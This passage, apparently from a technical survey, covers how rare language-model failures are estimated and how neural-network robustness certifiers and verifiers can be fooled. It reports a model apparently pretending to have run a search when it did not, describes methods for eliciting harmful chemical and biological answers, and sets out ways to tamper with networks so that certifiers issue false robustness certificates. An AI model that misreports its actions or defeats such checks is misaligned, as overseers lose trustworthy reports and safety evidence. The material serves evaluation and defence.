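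The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 999 old parts and the new one is equally likely. The new part's error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being among the 900 smallest. This holds for any distribution of errors and even if the network is inaccurate, although a poor network gets a wide margin.

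The 90 percent is an average over parts. If one part in ten comes from a desert route, coverage could be 40 percent for those parts and 95.6 percent for the rest, and the average would still be 90 percent. Coverage could be zero for any particular part, including one an adversary selects.

Some neural network verifiers now offer conformal results alongside proofs. On the worked network, a conformal check could draw 999 random inputs from the interval and record the smallest margin. A new random input would have a margin at least that large with 99.9 percent probability. There is a 58 percent chance that all 999 draws miss the strip, in which case the smallest recorded margin is positive. The conformal statement would still be valid, but it wouldn't prove the robustness claim, which is false on this interval.

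Coverage can fall when conditions change, because the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and harsher weather makes them all 1.5 times as large. The margin of 20 hours would then cover 73 percent of parts instead of 90 percent, and the engineer could not detect the drop from the calculation.

Williams and colleagues measured a failure of this kind in forecasts of how often a model misbehaves. They took conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and used its rate of misbehaviour to forecast the rate after release. Like conformal prediction, this method assumes that the test cases resemble the later ones. Across 60 forecasts for three GPT-5-series models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

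The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a faithful environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. Drawing more samples from the same simulation would not have corrected the error caused by these differences.

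### Forecasting failures from near misses

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a test of one million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures by measuring each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the unwanted answer. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal most of the time and a harmful answer once in a million attempts.

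They look at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. If it is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk in magnitude by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with every tenfold increase in queries, the highest probability will be 10^−4.5 among 10,000 queries and 10^−3.375, or about one in 2,400, among 100,000. The actual method fits a straight line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale and extends it. The justification comes from extreme value theory, which CLEVER also uses.

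For their main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and computed the probability that Claude models would give a specific harmful answer to each one. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72 percent of the time.

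The method's forecasts are usually informative but occasionally very wrong. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the other 28 percent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Jones and colleagues claim no bound and leave uncertainty estimates to future work. Their method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that the trend continues beyond the data. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a query contains a certain phrase, and one query in a million contains it. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9 percent chance of missing the phrase, in which case the fitted line would be the same as for a model without this flaw. A deployment of one million queries has a 63 percent chance of including the phrase.

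*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* raises a separate concern that the trend may reflect differences in how much harm a dataset's prompts induce more than variation in one model's outputs in a given situation. If so, a trend measured on one set of prompts might not hold for another.

### Making rare failures more common

Angell and colleagues make harmful answers more common during testing and then correct for the change, a technique called importance sampling. They first showed how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it produced at least one harmful answer for 74 percent of the requests.

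To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe. They sample answers from the altered model and weight each harmful one by

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the altered model).

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

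The estimate is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions would equal the true probability. A single run can still give a figure that is far too low if the altered model rarely gives the kind of harmful answer that the original gives. A limit on the weights would turn the estimate into a bound, and one version of the method has such a limit because it mixes the two models at every word or word fragment. If the two models are mixed equally, the weight can at most double at each step, so the limit for a 100-step answer is 2^100 (about 10^30), which is far too large to be useful.

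Other researchers have used related methods to choose prompts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its tests on question types where a model tends to fail and reports relative standard errors of about 1 percent for error rates between 0.01 and 0.1 percent. At an error rate of 0.01 percent, uniform sampling would need about 100 million questions to reach the same precision.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of extreme replies. The method needs only a model's replies, so the researchers could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the longest or most repetitive replies, vary them slightly, and repeat. They then multiply the shares kept at each stage to get the estimate. For example, six stages that each keep a tenth would give a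 probability of one in a million.

As few as 200 replies can be enough for an estimate, whereas 200 ordinary tests without a failure would only give an upper bound of 1.5 percent on the failure rate. But the prompts are strings of tokens that a formula generates from random numbers. Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities apply to that artificial distribution and are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

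### Low-probability estimation

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, studies whether researchers can use a network's internal workings to find failures too rare to sample. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) chose a problem whose answers could be checked. Given a small transformer and a precisely defined distribution of inputs, they estimated the probability that a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000.

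Two of their methods search for inputs that produce the token and use importance sampling to correct for the search. Another, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's internal activations on random inputs, splits each into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. A thousand inputs give a million artificial activations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the real ones did. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, although the method only ensures that they are uncorrelated.

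Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, but neither gives a bound. Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the input searches often return exactly zero for the rarest tokens and that the decomposition tends to overestimate. They also point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application.

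Parulekar and Liu's own method works through stages like those of Eshra and colleagues, but on internal activations. It was less biased than the decomposition in models with one and four layers. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the decomposition could score better because its errors were usually overestimates. That tendency appeared in tests on small models and does not prove that the estimate will be high enough for a new model.

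The Alignment Research Center has since turned to theory on simpler networks. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes the center's "matching sampling principle", a conjecture that an algorithm using a network's structure can estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling. Even if the conjecture is true, matching the accuracy of sampling wouldn't by itself provide a worst-case bound.

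*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's long-term plan, which is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator must stay accurate throughout this training, which could otherwise lower the estimate without lowering the risk. Something similar happened to the classifier in Gomes's experiments that learned to resist one-step attacks by hiding its gradients.

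## Errors in the design and code of certifiers

A certificate can be false even when the theorem behind it is correct and all its assumptions hold, because the program that issues it may not compute what the theorem requires. The fault can lie in the choice of algorithm or in a single line of code, and in both cases the program runs normally and prints a radius.

This happened with globally robust networks, image classifiers that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021 with a certifier based on Lipschitz constants. For each pair of classes, the certifier computes an upper bound L on how much the margin between their scores can change per unit of Euclidean distance between inputs. L is the product of the Lipschitz constants of all the layers except the last, multiplied by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors in the last layer. The certifier certifies a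 prediction at distance e if its margin over every other class is larger than e × L for that pair. The values of L depend only on the network, so the program computes them once and can then check any prediction almost instantly.

The theorem is correct, but Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three ways to make the program certify predictions that small changes to the input could overturn. One exploits floating-point rounding, and the other two exploit ordinary bugs. They also point out that the algorithm for the layer constants would give no guarantee even if the code had no bugs.

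### Power iteration

Power iteration estimates a layer's constant, the largest factor by which its weight matrix M can stretch a vector. It starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. This turns v towards the direction that M stretches most. After a fixed number of steps, the program returns ‖Mv‖/‖v‖.

That ratio is the factor by which M stretches one particular vector, so it can't exceed the largest factor and is usually a little below it. Any error from stopping early therefore makes the certified radius too large.

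Suppose M multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 0.95, so its true constant is 1. Starting from v = (0.1, 1), power iteration gives 0.9514 after five steps and 0.9537 after ten. The estimate changes so little that a user could easily think it had converged. If ten layers each had this error, the product of their estimated constants would be 0.62 instead of 1, and the program would report a radius 1.6 times as large as the theorem allows.

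An unlucky starting vector can make the method fail completely. The last layer of the worked network has the weights −2000, 4000 and −2000. If v starts as (1, 1, 1), the three products cancel, v becomes zero, and the estimated constant is zero instead of about 4,899. With a random start, the products would almost never cancel exactly, and the method would give the right answer for this layer after one step. But Leino's certifier does not account for the chance that they do cancel.

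Power iteration is reasonable during training, when the program must estimate L quickly and thousands of times, and nobody relies on any single estimate. Tobler and colleagues accept Leino's program for training but object to using the same estimate afterwards to certify predictions.

### Two bugs

To prevent overflow, a program normally rescales v to length 1 after each step by dividing it by its length. Leino's program first adds 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. The addition makes no difference with ordinary weights. But if a layer consists of a single weight of 10⁻⁵, one step multiplies v by 10⁻¹⁰, and dividing by 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁹ leaves a vector of length 1/11 instead of 1. Further steps shrink it again, and the program ends up with a constant about 6 percent below the true one.

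An attacker can make the error much larger. Tobler and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with no protection against adversarial examples. Its accuracy was 98.45 percent. They then repeatedly halved all the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. ReLU preserves such scaling, so the network's predictions and the true value of L stayed essentially the same. But the value of L that the program computed became very small, so the program reported that 98.42 percent of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at a Euclidean distance of 1.58.

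Tobler's team found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the images that the program had certified, so at most 13.2 percent of the test images can be robust at 1.58. Someone could publish such a network online and claim near-perfect robustness, and anyone who checked it with the original certifier would confirm the claim.

The second bug is in the comparison of scores. The program adds an extra "not robust" class, whose score should be the highest value of

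(rival's score) + e × L

among all the rivals. If this exceeds the winning score, the program withholds the certificate. To leave the winner itself out of the comparison, the program sets its entry to minus infinity. The bug is that it does the same to every class whose score equals the winner's. When all the scores are equal, no rivals remain, the "not robust" class scores minus infinity, and the program certifies the prediction at every distance.

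Equal scores mean a margin of zero, so the input lies on a decision boundary and the correct certified radius is zero. Such inputs rarely occur by chance, but an attacker who knows the weights can search for one by gradient descent. Tobler's team found such inputs for networks trained on digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10 photographs.

A normal accuracy test would probably miss both bugs. The first appears only when weights are unusually small, and the second only when scores are tied. Neither condition is likely to arise unless someone looks for it.

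### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer states what each routine must guarantee. Dafny accepts a routine only if it can prove that the routine always meets its guarantee. The program's top-level guarantee is that if it certifies a list of scores at distance e, no change of length up to e alters the predicted class of any input that produces those scores.

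Power iteration can't meet such a guarantee, so they replaced it with Gram iteration, which approaches the constant from above. It relies on two facts:

- The Frobenius norm of a matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is never smaller than the largest stretching factor.
- The largest stretching factor of MᵀM is the square of that of M.

The program replaces M with MᵀM n times, computes the Frobenius norm of the result, and takes the square root n times. Each squaring makes the largest factor more dominant, which tightens the bound. The table compares the two methods on the earlier example, whose true constant is 1.

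| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.9505 | 1.3793 |
| 1 | 0.9506 | 1.1606 |
| 2 | 0.9508 | 1.0657 |
| 5 | 0.9514 | 1.0006 |
| 10 | 0.9537 | 1.0000 |

Stopping Gram iteration early only makes the certified radius smaller than necessary. The rest of the program is also designed so that approximations can only shrink the radius. It computes with exact fractions, and when it shortens them to 16 decimal places, it adds a bound on the resulting error. To find the square root of x, it starts with a guess r above the root and repeatedly replaces r with the average of r and x/r. For the square root of 2, the guesses are 2, 1.5, 1.4167 and so on, always above the true value.

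This caution can make a bound extremely loose. On a toy network with weights near 10⁻³⁸, the original program computed L = 0 and certified everything. The Dafny program computed a valid upper bound, but it was about 3 × 10²⁶ times the true value.

The number of certified predictions fell only slightly on realistic networks. The table shows the share of 10,000 test images that each program certified, whether or not the classification was correct.

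| Data and distance | Dafny program | Original program | Time to compute L in Dafny |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.76% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing, 0.25 | 83.65% | 83.70% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 0.141 | 46.12% | 46.42% | 19 hours |

The close agreement suggests that power iteration did little harm on these three networks, which nobody had tampered with. A user could therefore have run the original program on such networks for years without noticing a problem. Attacks on the MNIST network showed that its robust share is at most 97.46 percent, so the proved figure is within 1.72 percentage points of the true share.

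The Dafny program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants added before each ReLU). It would have to reject the network in the worked example, whose ReLU thresholds are bias terms, although Tobler's team expects adding support for them to be straightforward. The restriction to simple networks has a larger effect on accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network had 35.95 percent certified accuracy, while the best unverified result at the same distance, from a more advanced design, was 78.1 percent.

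Tobler's team also entered the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two facts behind Gram iteration into the proof as axioms. These are textbook results, so the main risk is a mistake in writing them down. The proof models the network in exact arithmetic, which deployed networks don't use.

### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

Tobler and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a program correct takes about ten times as much work as writing it. That much work is feasible for a short certifier but impractical for a large verifier with branch and bound, GPU code and an external solver. Developers of large verifiers mostly rely on testing, although soundness is hard to test.

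The usual test for such errors is to compare the answers of different tools. But if no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof looks like a success on a hard problem. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no participant had found a counterexample to any of them. Zhou and colleagues recount that the organisers later established that Marabou's result was unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver.

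The benchmark's design made such an error hard to detect. Its proposers had removed images for which a strong attack found an adversarial example, so that tools would spend their time on harder cases. This also removed most of the cases that could have exposed a false proof.

The 2026 competition used the vision-transformer benchmark again. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 properties, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 123, according to Ladner and colleagues. Again no tool found a counterexample, and ACT received full points. Its additional proofs may all be correct, but the competition had no way to check them.

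Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to supply the missing test cases. For half of the inputs in each dataset, they chose a random change within the allowed distance and a random wrong class. They then trained the network to give that wrong class for the changed input, but the right class everywhere an attack might search.

Two adjustments made this training work. First, it stopped rewarding the wrong class at the chosen point once that class's lead reached a small limit, because a large lead would make the surrounding scores slope towards the point and guide an attack there. Second, each round of training also included the altered inputs from several recent rounds, because teaching the network to resist the latest attack often made it vulnerable again to earlier ones.

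They then ran a stronger attack and discarded every counterexample it found, along with any planted point that the network classified correctly. The benchmark combines the remaining 206 counterexamples with ordinary inputs, so a developer can't pass by never reporting a proof.

Most verifiers run an attack first and begin the proof only if the attack finds no counterexample. If a property is known to be false but its counterexamples are hidden from attacks, the verifier has to run its proof code, and any proof it reports reveals a bug. A benchmark built this way exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, three of the best-known verifiers.

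The 2026 competition included 60 properties of two networks built in this way. SuperSimple's standard attack found none of the hidden counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45, so a good verifier can often find what a standard attack misses. The organisers penalised one of α,β-CROWN's answers and eight of NeuralSAT's.

### Reading the competition's error counts

Ladner and colleagues publish a table of incorrect results for the main track of the 2026 competition. Its heading adds "or Missing CE" (counterexample), so the table combines two very different kinds of error. One is a false proof that an unsafe network is safe. The other is a claimed violation without a valid counterexample, which a user can detect by running the network once.

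| Tool | Penalised answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---:|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on hidden counterexamples |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 3-SAT formulas |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | 3-SAT formulas |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | Hidden counterexamples |

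Agate accounts for 84 percent of the total. Its developer attributes the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out. The tool produced no valid counterexamples in the whole track and finished last with a score of zero, but the bug probably would not have misled a careful user about safety.

ACT's three penalties on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, concern properties that other tools proved. If those proofs are right, ACT must have reported violations that don't exist. ACT also received seven penalties on distorted digits. It proved all 64 true properties in that benchmark and refuted one of the eight false ones, so the penalties must concern the other seven. ACT either called those seven true, which would be a more worrying error, or supplied invalid counterexamples, and the published counts don't show which.

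NeuralSAT's record on the sentence classifiers is similar. Of the 1,080 properties, 418 are true and 662 are false. NeuralSAT correctly proved 390 of the true properties and refuted 573 of the false ones, so at most 28 of its 86 penalties concern true properties. At least 58 concern false properties, and some or all of those could be false proofs.

The table can also undercount errors. The organisers can reject a proof only if some tool supplies a valid counterexample, so they count a false proof as correct if no tool finds one. The 3-SAT benchmark is an exception in principle, because its author knows which formulas have solutions. Ladner's team plan to explore using such known answers to judge results in future competitions.

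### What a low error count shows

SobolBox, which relies on sampling, had only two penalised answers in 2026, down from 55 the year before. Its developer still describes its proofs as unsound. Other tools proved at least 203 of the 204 properties that SobolBox reported as true without being contradicted.

SobolBox's low error count is impressive for a method that proves nothing, but it is little evidence of how the method would perform on a network with hundreds of inputs, or on one designed to fool it. SobolBox reported properties as true almost exclusively on networks with five inputs or fewer, where samples can cover the allowed region fairly densely. It reported no property as true on the sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs, or on most of the larger networks it attempted. It also didn't enter the benchmark with hidden counterexamples.

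Vibecheck, the runner-up, had no penalised answers. Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, wrote it, mostly running the model Opus 4.8. Unlike SobolBox, Vibecheck uses methods that are sound if implemented correctly, including linear bounds and branch and bound. It reported 1,947 proofs in the main track, and no tool contradicted any of them.

Those proofs are not independent, because the properties come in groups that share networks and code paths, and the organisers recognise a false proof only when another tool refutes it. The zero-failure formula from the previous section therefore cannot bound the rate of false proofs. It would put the rate below 0.16 percent with 95 percent confidence if the proofs were independent draws from some population and the organisers could recognise every false one.

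Vibecheck's behaviour on false properties is a better measure of its soundness. It found counterexamples to 1,161 of them, but a program that runs an attack and answers "true" whenever the attack fails would have passed those cases too. The cases where a counterexample exists but Vibecheck didn't find it are more informative. α,β-CROWN supplied an accepted counterexample in at least 22 such cases: 14 on traffic-sign classifiers, six on SoundnessBench and two on malware classifiers. Vibecheck left them undecided, as a sound verifier should. With no failures in 22 cases, the same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate of only 13 percent, and this assumes the cases are random draws.

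These errors are not specific to code written by AI. NeuralSAT and nnenum are established research tools, and both had far more penalised answers than Vibecheck. A tool with no penalties may still offer guarantees that are not proofs. NNV and n2v had no penalties, but both include a mode based on conformal prediction, which offers only probabilistic guarantees.

### Proofs that another program can check

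Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Proof-producing verifiers are meant to make a finding that no counterexample exists checkable too. They record the steps of their proof, and a separate, much simpler program checks the record.

The modified worked network, with 500 in place of 2000, shows how this works. Branch and bound proved that its margin stays positive on the whole interval from −1 to 1, after trying and splitting two pieces that failed. The record can leave out the failed attempts and list only the final pieces:

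| Piece | Lower bound at left end | Lower bound at right end |
|---|---:|---:|
| −1 to 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 to 0.501 | 0.9 | 0.3998 |
| 0.501 to 1 | 0.3998 | 0.8 |

The record also lists which ReLUs are on or off in each piece, and the straight line that replaces the one ReLU still unstable in the last piece. The checker confirms that the pieces cover the whole interval, that the on-off states are right, and that the replacement line never falls below the ReLU on the last piece. The lower bound is then a straight line on each piece, so the checker only needs to confirm that it is positive at both ends of each piece.

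The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the pieces or the line. A bug in the search could produce a bad record, but the checker would reject it. No valid record can exist for the original network on this interval, because the margin at 0.501 is −1.1002, so any lower bound there must also be negative.

The main drawback is the length of the record, which grows with the number of final pieces. Interval propagation needed 1,025 pieces to prove the same claim, so its record would be more than 300 times as long. On large networks, a verifier may create far more pieces. It has to save the reasoning for each one, and the checker has to repeat the calculations. A verifier that doesn't store enough information to reconstruct its bounds would need new code to produce a record.

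Zhou and colleagues note that proof production is tied to the verifier that supports it, so it can't check most other tools' answers. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs from competitors as a longer-term goal. In the 2026 competition, tools did not have to supply proofs for their positive answers, including the winner's 1,982.

The checker itself can contain bugs, but it does no searching, so it can be short enough to prove correct. Tobler's team similarly proved only the certifier correct and left the complicated training program unverified. Even then, a proof covers only the network and the specification that the checker reads.

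## Rounding error and the gap between the verified and the deployed network

Most verifiers analyze a network as if its arithmetic were exact, but a deployed network rounds almost every result, so a property correctly proved for the exact network can fail for the deployed one. Rounding in the verifier's own calculations can also make a certified radius too large.

### Why the order of additions matters

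Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of significant binary digits and a power of two. Double precision uses 64 bits per number and has 53 significant digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^53 (about 9 × 10¹⁵), but only even ones just above that, so adding 1 to 2^53 gives 2^53 again. Szász and colleagues point out that 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 therefore comes to 0 when computed from left to right, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes to 1. The sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which has 24 significant digits.

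A neuron may add up thousands of products. A graphics processor (GPU) splits that sum into parts and combines the partial results in an order that depends on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs processed together (the batch size).

Rounding errors are normally tiny. In single precision, rounding changes the example network's margin by roughly 10⁻⁷ at inputs up to 0.5, where the true margin is at least 0.9. Rounding can change a prediction only if the margin is very close to zero or if the network computes intermediate values far larger than the margin.

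### Inputs that contradict a complete verifier

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs with margins very close to zero. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes the problem to a commercial solver working in floating point. Their networks classified MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with ℓ∞ radii of 0.1 and 2/255. The search had three steps:

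1. Take a test image that the verifier declares robust and darken it until the verdict is about to change. The aim is to find two brightness levels less than 10⁻⁷ apart with different verdicts, and keep the one declared robust.
2. Use the verifier to find an input in the ball around the darkened image where the margin is almost as small as possible.
3. Change small patches of that input at random, by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, and keep the changes that lower the margin.

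They tried this on 32 images from each dataset, with five ways of computing the same network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an input inside the ball that the running network classified differently, although the verifier had ruled this out. On CIFAR-10, the search succeeded for 25 of the 32 images with Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, compared with six and seven for the two other GPU methods.

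The incomplete verifier CROWN was harder to contradict because its bounds are loose. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits as robust but none of the darkened ones, so it issued no false certificates for the darkened digits. Jia and Rinard then built a network to make CROWN issue one. In exact arithmetic, the network's two scores differed by only 10⁻⁷ in the worst case. CROWN certified the prediction, but rounding reversed it under all five methods of computation. A later layer can multiply both scores by ten million, so the gap need not look suspiciously small.

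### Certificates that fail at their own radius

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found false certificates for unaltered test images by searching just inside the certified radius, whereas Jia and Rinard had to darken their images first. For one image of a digit, a linear classifier had a certified radius of 333.6087764918925 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 255), and Jin and colleagues found an adversarial example at a computed distance of 333.6087764918924.

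Computing that distance also involves rounding, so they used two tests. The lenient test uses the distance that ordinary software computes, while the strict test uses a proved upper bound on the true distance.

| Classifier and certification method | Test | False certificates |
|---|---|---:|
| Linear, worst of 45 models, exact formula | Lenient | 23.24% |
| Linear, worst of 45 models, exact formula | Strict | 0.16% |
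| Network with one hidden neuron, β-CROWN | Lenient | 53 of 2,078 (2.6%) |
| Ordinary small network, mixed-integer solver | Lenient | 1,531 of 9,671 (15.8%) |
| Network with only positive hidden weights, same solver | Lenient | 5,108 of 8,406 (60.8%) |

These percentages overstate the practical risk in two ways. For the neural networks, Jin and colleagues first found an adversarial example and then asked the verifier to certify exactly that distance. The results therefore measure how often a verifier fails at the boundary, and the failure rate at a radius chosen in advance could be far lower. The lenient test also counts examples that may lie just outside the radius. The linear model with the 23.24 percent failure rate had no failures under the strict test, although 11 of the 45 models had some. Jin and colleagues did not run the strict test on the neural networks.

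No fixed reduction in the reported radius is enough to account for rounding error in every model. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers with rounding errors as large as 1,000 in the radius, and say it is easy to build one that still fails after subtracting 0.1. Jia and Rinard also reject verifying a radius of 0.1 and then claiming only 0.09999 as a solution.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

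A verifier can account for all its own rounding and still give a bound that is false for the deployed network. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network computed in exact arithmetic. Practical soundness requires the bounds to hold for every output the deployed network can produce on its actual hardware and software.

Interval propagation shows the difference. A careful implementation uses outward rounding, which means that it rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up. The interval then always contains the exact result. Consider this sum in double precision:

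1 + 1 + 2^53 − 2^53.

When the verifier adds the terms from left to right, every step is exact and the interval is [2, 2]. But a computer that starts with 2^53 and adds the ones separately loses both to rounding and returns 0. The interval contains the exact sum but not the computer's answer. If the verifier had followed the computer's order, it would have obtained [0, 4], which contains both results.

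Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as a deterministic deployment. The order is usually unknown during verification and may vary between runs. Covering every order would require finding the one that gives the lowest result. Simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find it, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

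To test existing verifiers, researchers altered a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on how it was run. Its accuracy was 98.11 percent in some settings and 0.11 percent in others. One version failed in single precision but worked in double precision. Another failed when PyTorch, a common machine learning library, processed one image at a time on a GPU, but worked when it processed ten together.

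All eight verifiers tested, including MIPVerify, β-CROWN and DeepPoly, certified images on a network altered to fail at a different precision from the verifier's own. They also all missed the hardest of three versions sensitive to the order of operations. That version did not misbehave in any of the eight environments tested, so the verifiers missed a possible failure rather than an observed one. The precision result is more worrying because most of the verifiers ran in double precision, while many networks run in single precision.

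### The competition's tolerance rule

Organisers of the annual verification competition need a rule for counterexamples that are valid only up to rounding error. Earlier contests allowed small violations of the specification, which could change the correct answer. On the worked network, the robustness claim is true for e = 0.5004. With an input tolerance of 0.0001, the organisers would have to accept x = 0.5005, where the margin is −0.1001, as a counterexample. One tool could then prove the claim and another refute it, with both answers counted as correct.

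Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026, an input submitted as a counterexample had to satisfy the specification's input conditions exactly. The organisers ran each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output also met the conditions for a counterexample exactly, the organisers penalised any tool that had reported a proof. If the output met them only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input received full points, but the organisers did not penalise tools that had reported a proof.

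Two tools can therefore give opposite answers to a borderline problem and both receive full points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Specifying the software makes the verdict reproducible, but another version or processor might compute a margin of the opposite sign. Exact arithmetic would give a single answer, but it might not match what any deployed copy of the network does. In such cases, whether the network is robust depends on the implementation.

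### Honestly trained and tampered networks

Many of these failures involve either altered weights or inputs very close to the decision boundary, so someone who trains a network honestly might reasonably ignore them. The best evidence on this objection comes from *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), which tested the Dafny certifier of Tobler and colleagues. That certifier computes in exact fractions, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network itself.

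Murray found false certificates for all three of the original networks, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on every certified test image found no failures. The attack could have missed some failures, and it searched only images with 8-bit pixel values. Still, the result suggests that rounding is a minor risk for honestly trained networks in single precision.

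Murray then altered the weights to add a large constant inside each network and subtract it again later. The two cancel in exact arithmetic but may not on a computer. Suppose the designer of the worked network adds 2^24 to the margin and then subtracts it, in single precision. For any x from 0 to 0.5, the true margin is between 0.9 and 1, but the sum rounds to 2^24 and the computed margin is 0. The robustness claim at e = 0.5 is therefore true for the exact network but false for the single-precision one that runs.

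The altered digit classifier was 98.33 percent accurate, compared with 98.40 percent before the alteration. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, and the attack disproved 24 of those certificates. It also disproved 204 certificates (2.5 percent) for clothing images and 370 (7.9 percent) for CIFAR-10 photographs. These figures are minimums, and they are for ordinary test images at standard radii.

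Rounding therefore matters most when someone uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source, a use that Jia and Rinard describe. It also matters more at low precision. When Murray ran the honestly trained networks with 16-bit numbers, the radii of the false certificates rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009, thousands of times larger than in single precision. Large language models commonly run at 16-bit precision or lower.

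### Remedies and their costs

When Jin and colleagues used outward rounding to recompute their radii for random linear classifiers, the attack's success rate fell from about 50 percent under the lenient test to zero. Outward rounding takes extra arithmetic and protects the certifier's own calculation, but rounding in the network needs a separate allowance.

Murray's certifier calculates such an allowance. In a sum of n products, the rounding error is at most about n × u times the sum of the products' absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of one operation. This holds for every order of addition. For the four-term sum above, the allowance is about 8, easily enough to cover both 2 and 0. The certifier carries these errors through the layers and issues a certificate only if

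computed margin > L × e + E₀ + E₁,

where E₀ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original input and E₁ bounds it anywhere in the ball. The table shows the share of test cases certified in single precision. For the last column, Murray also ran each input in double precision to obtain tighter allowances.

| Data and radius | No allowance | With allowance | With measurements |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
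| MNIST digits, 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing, 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS particle physics data, 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

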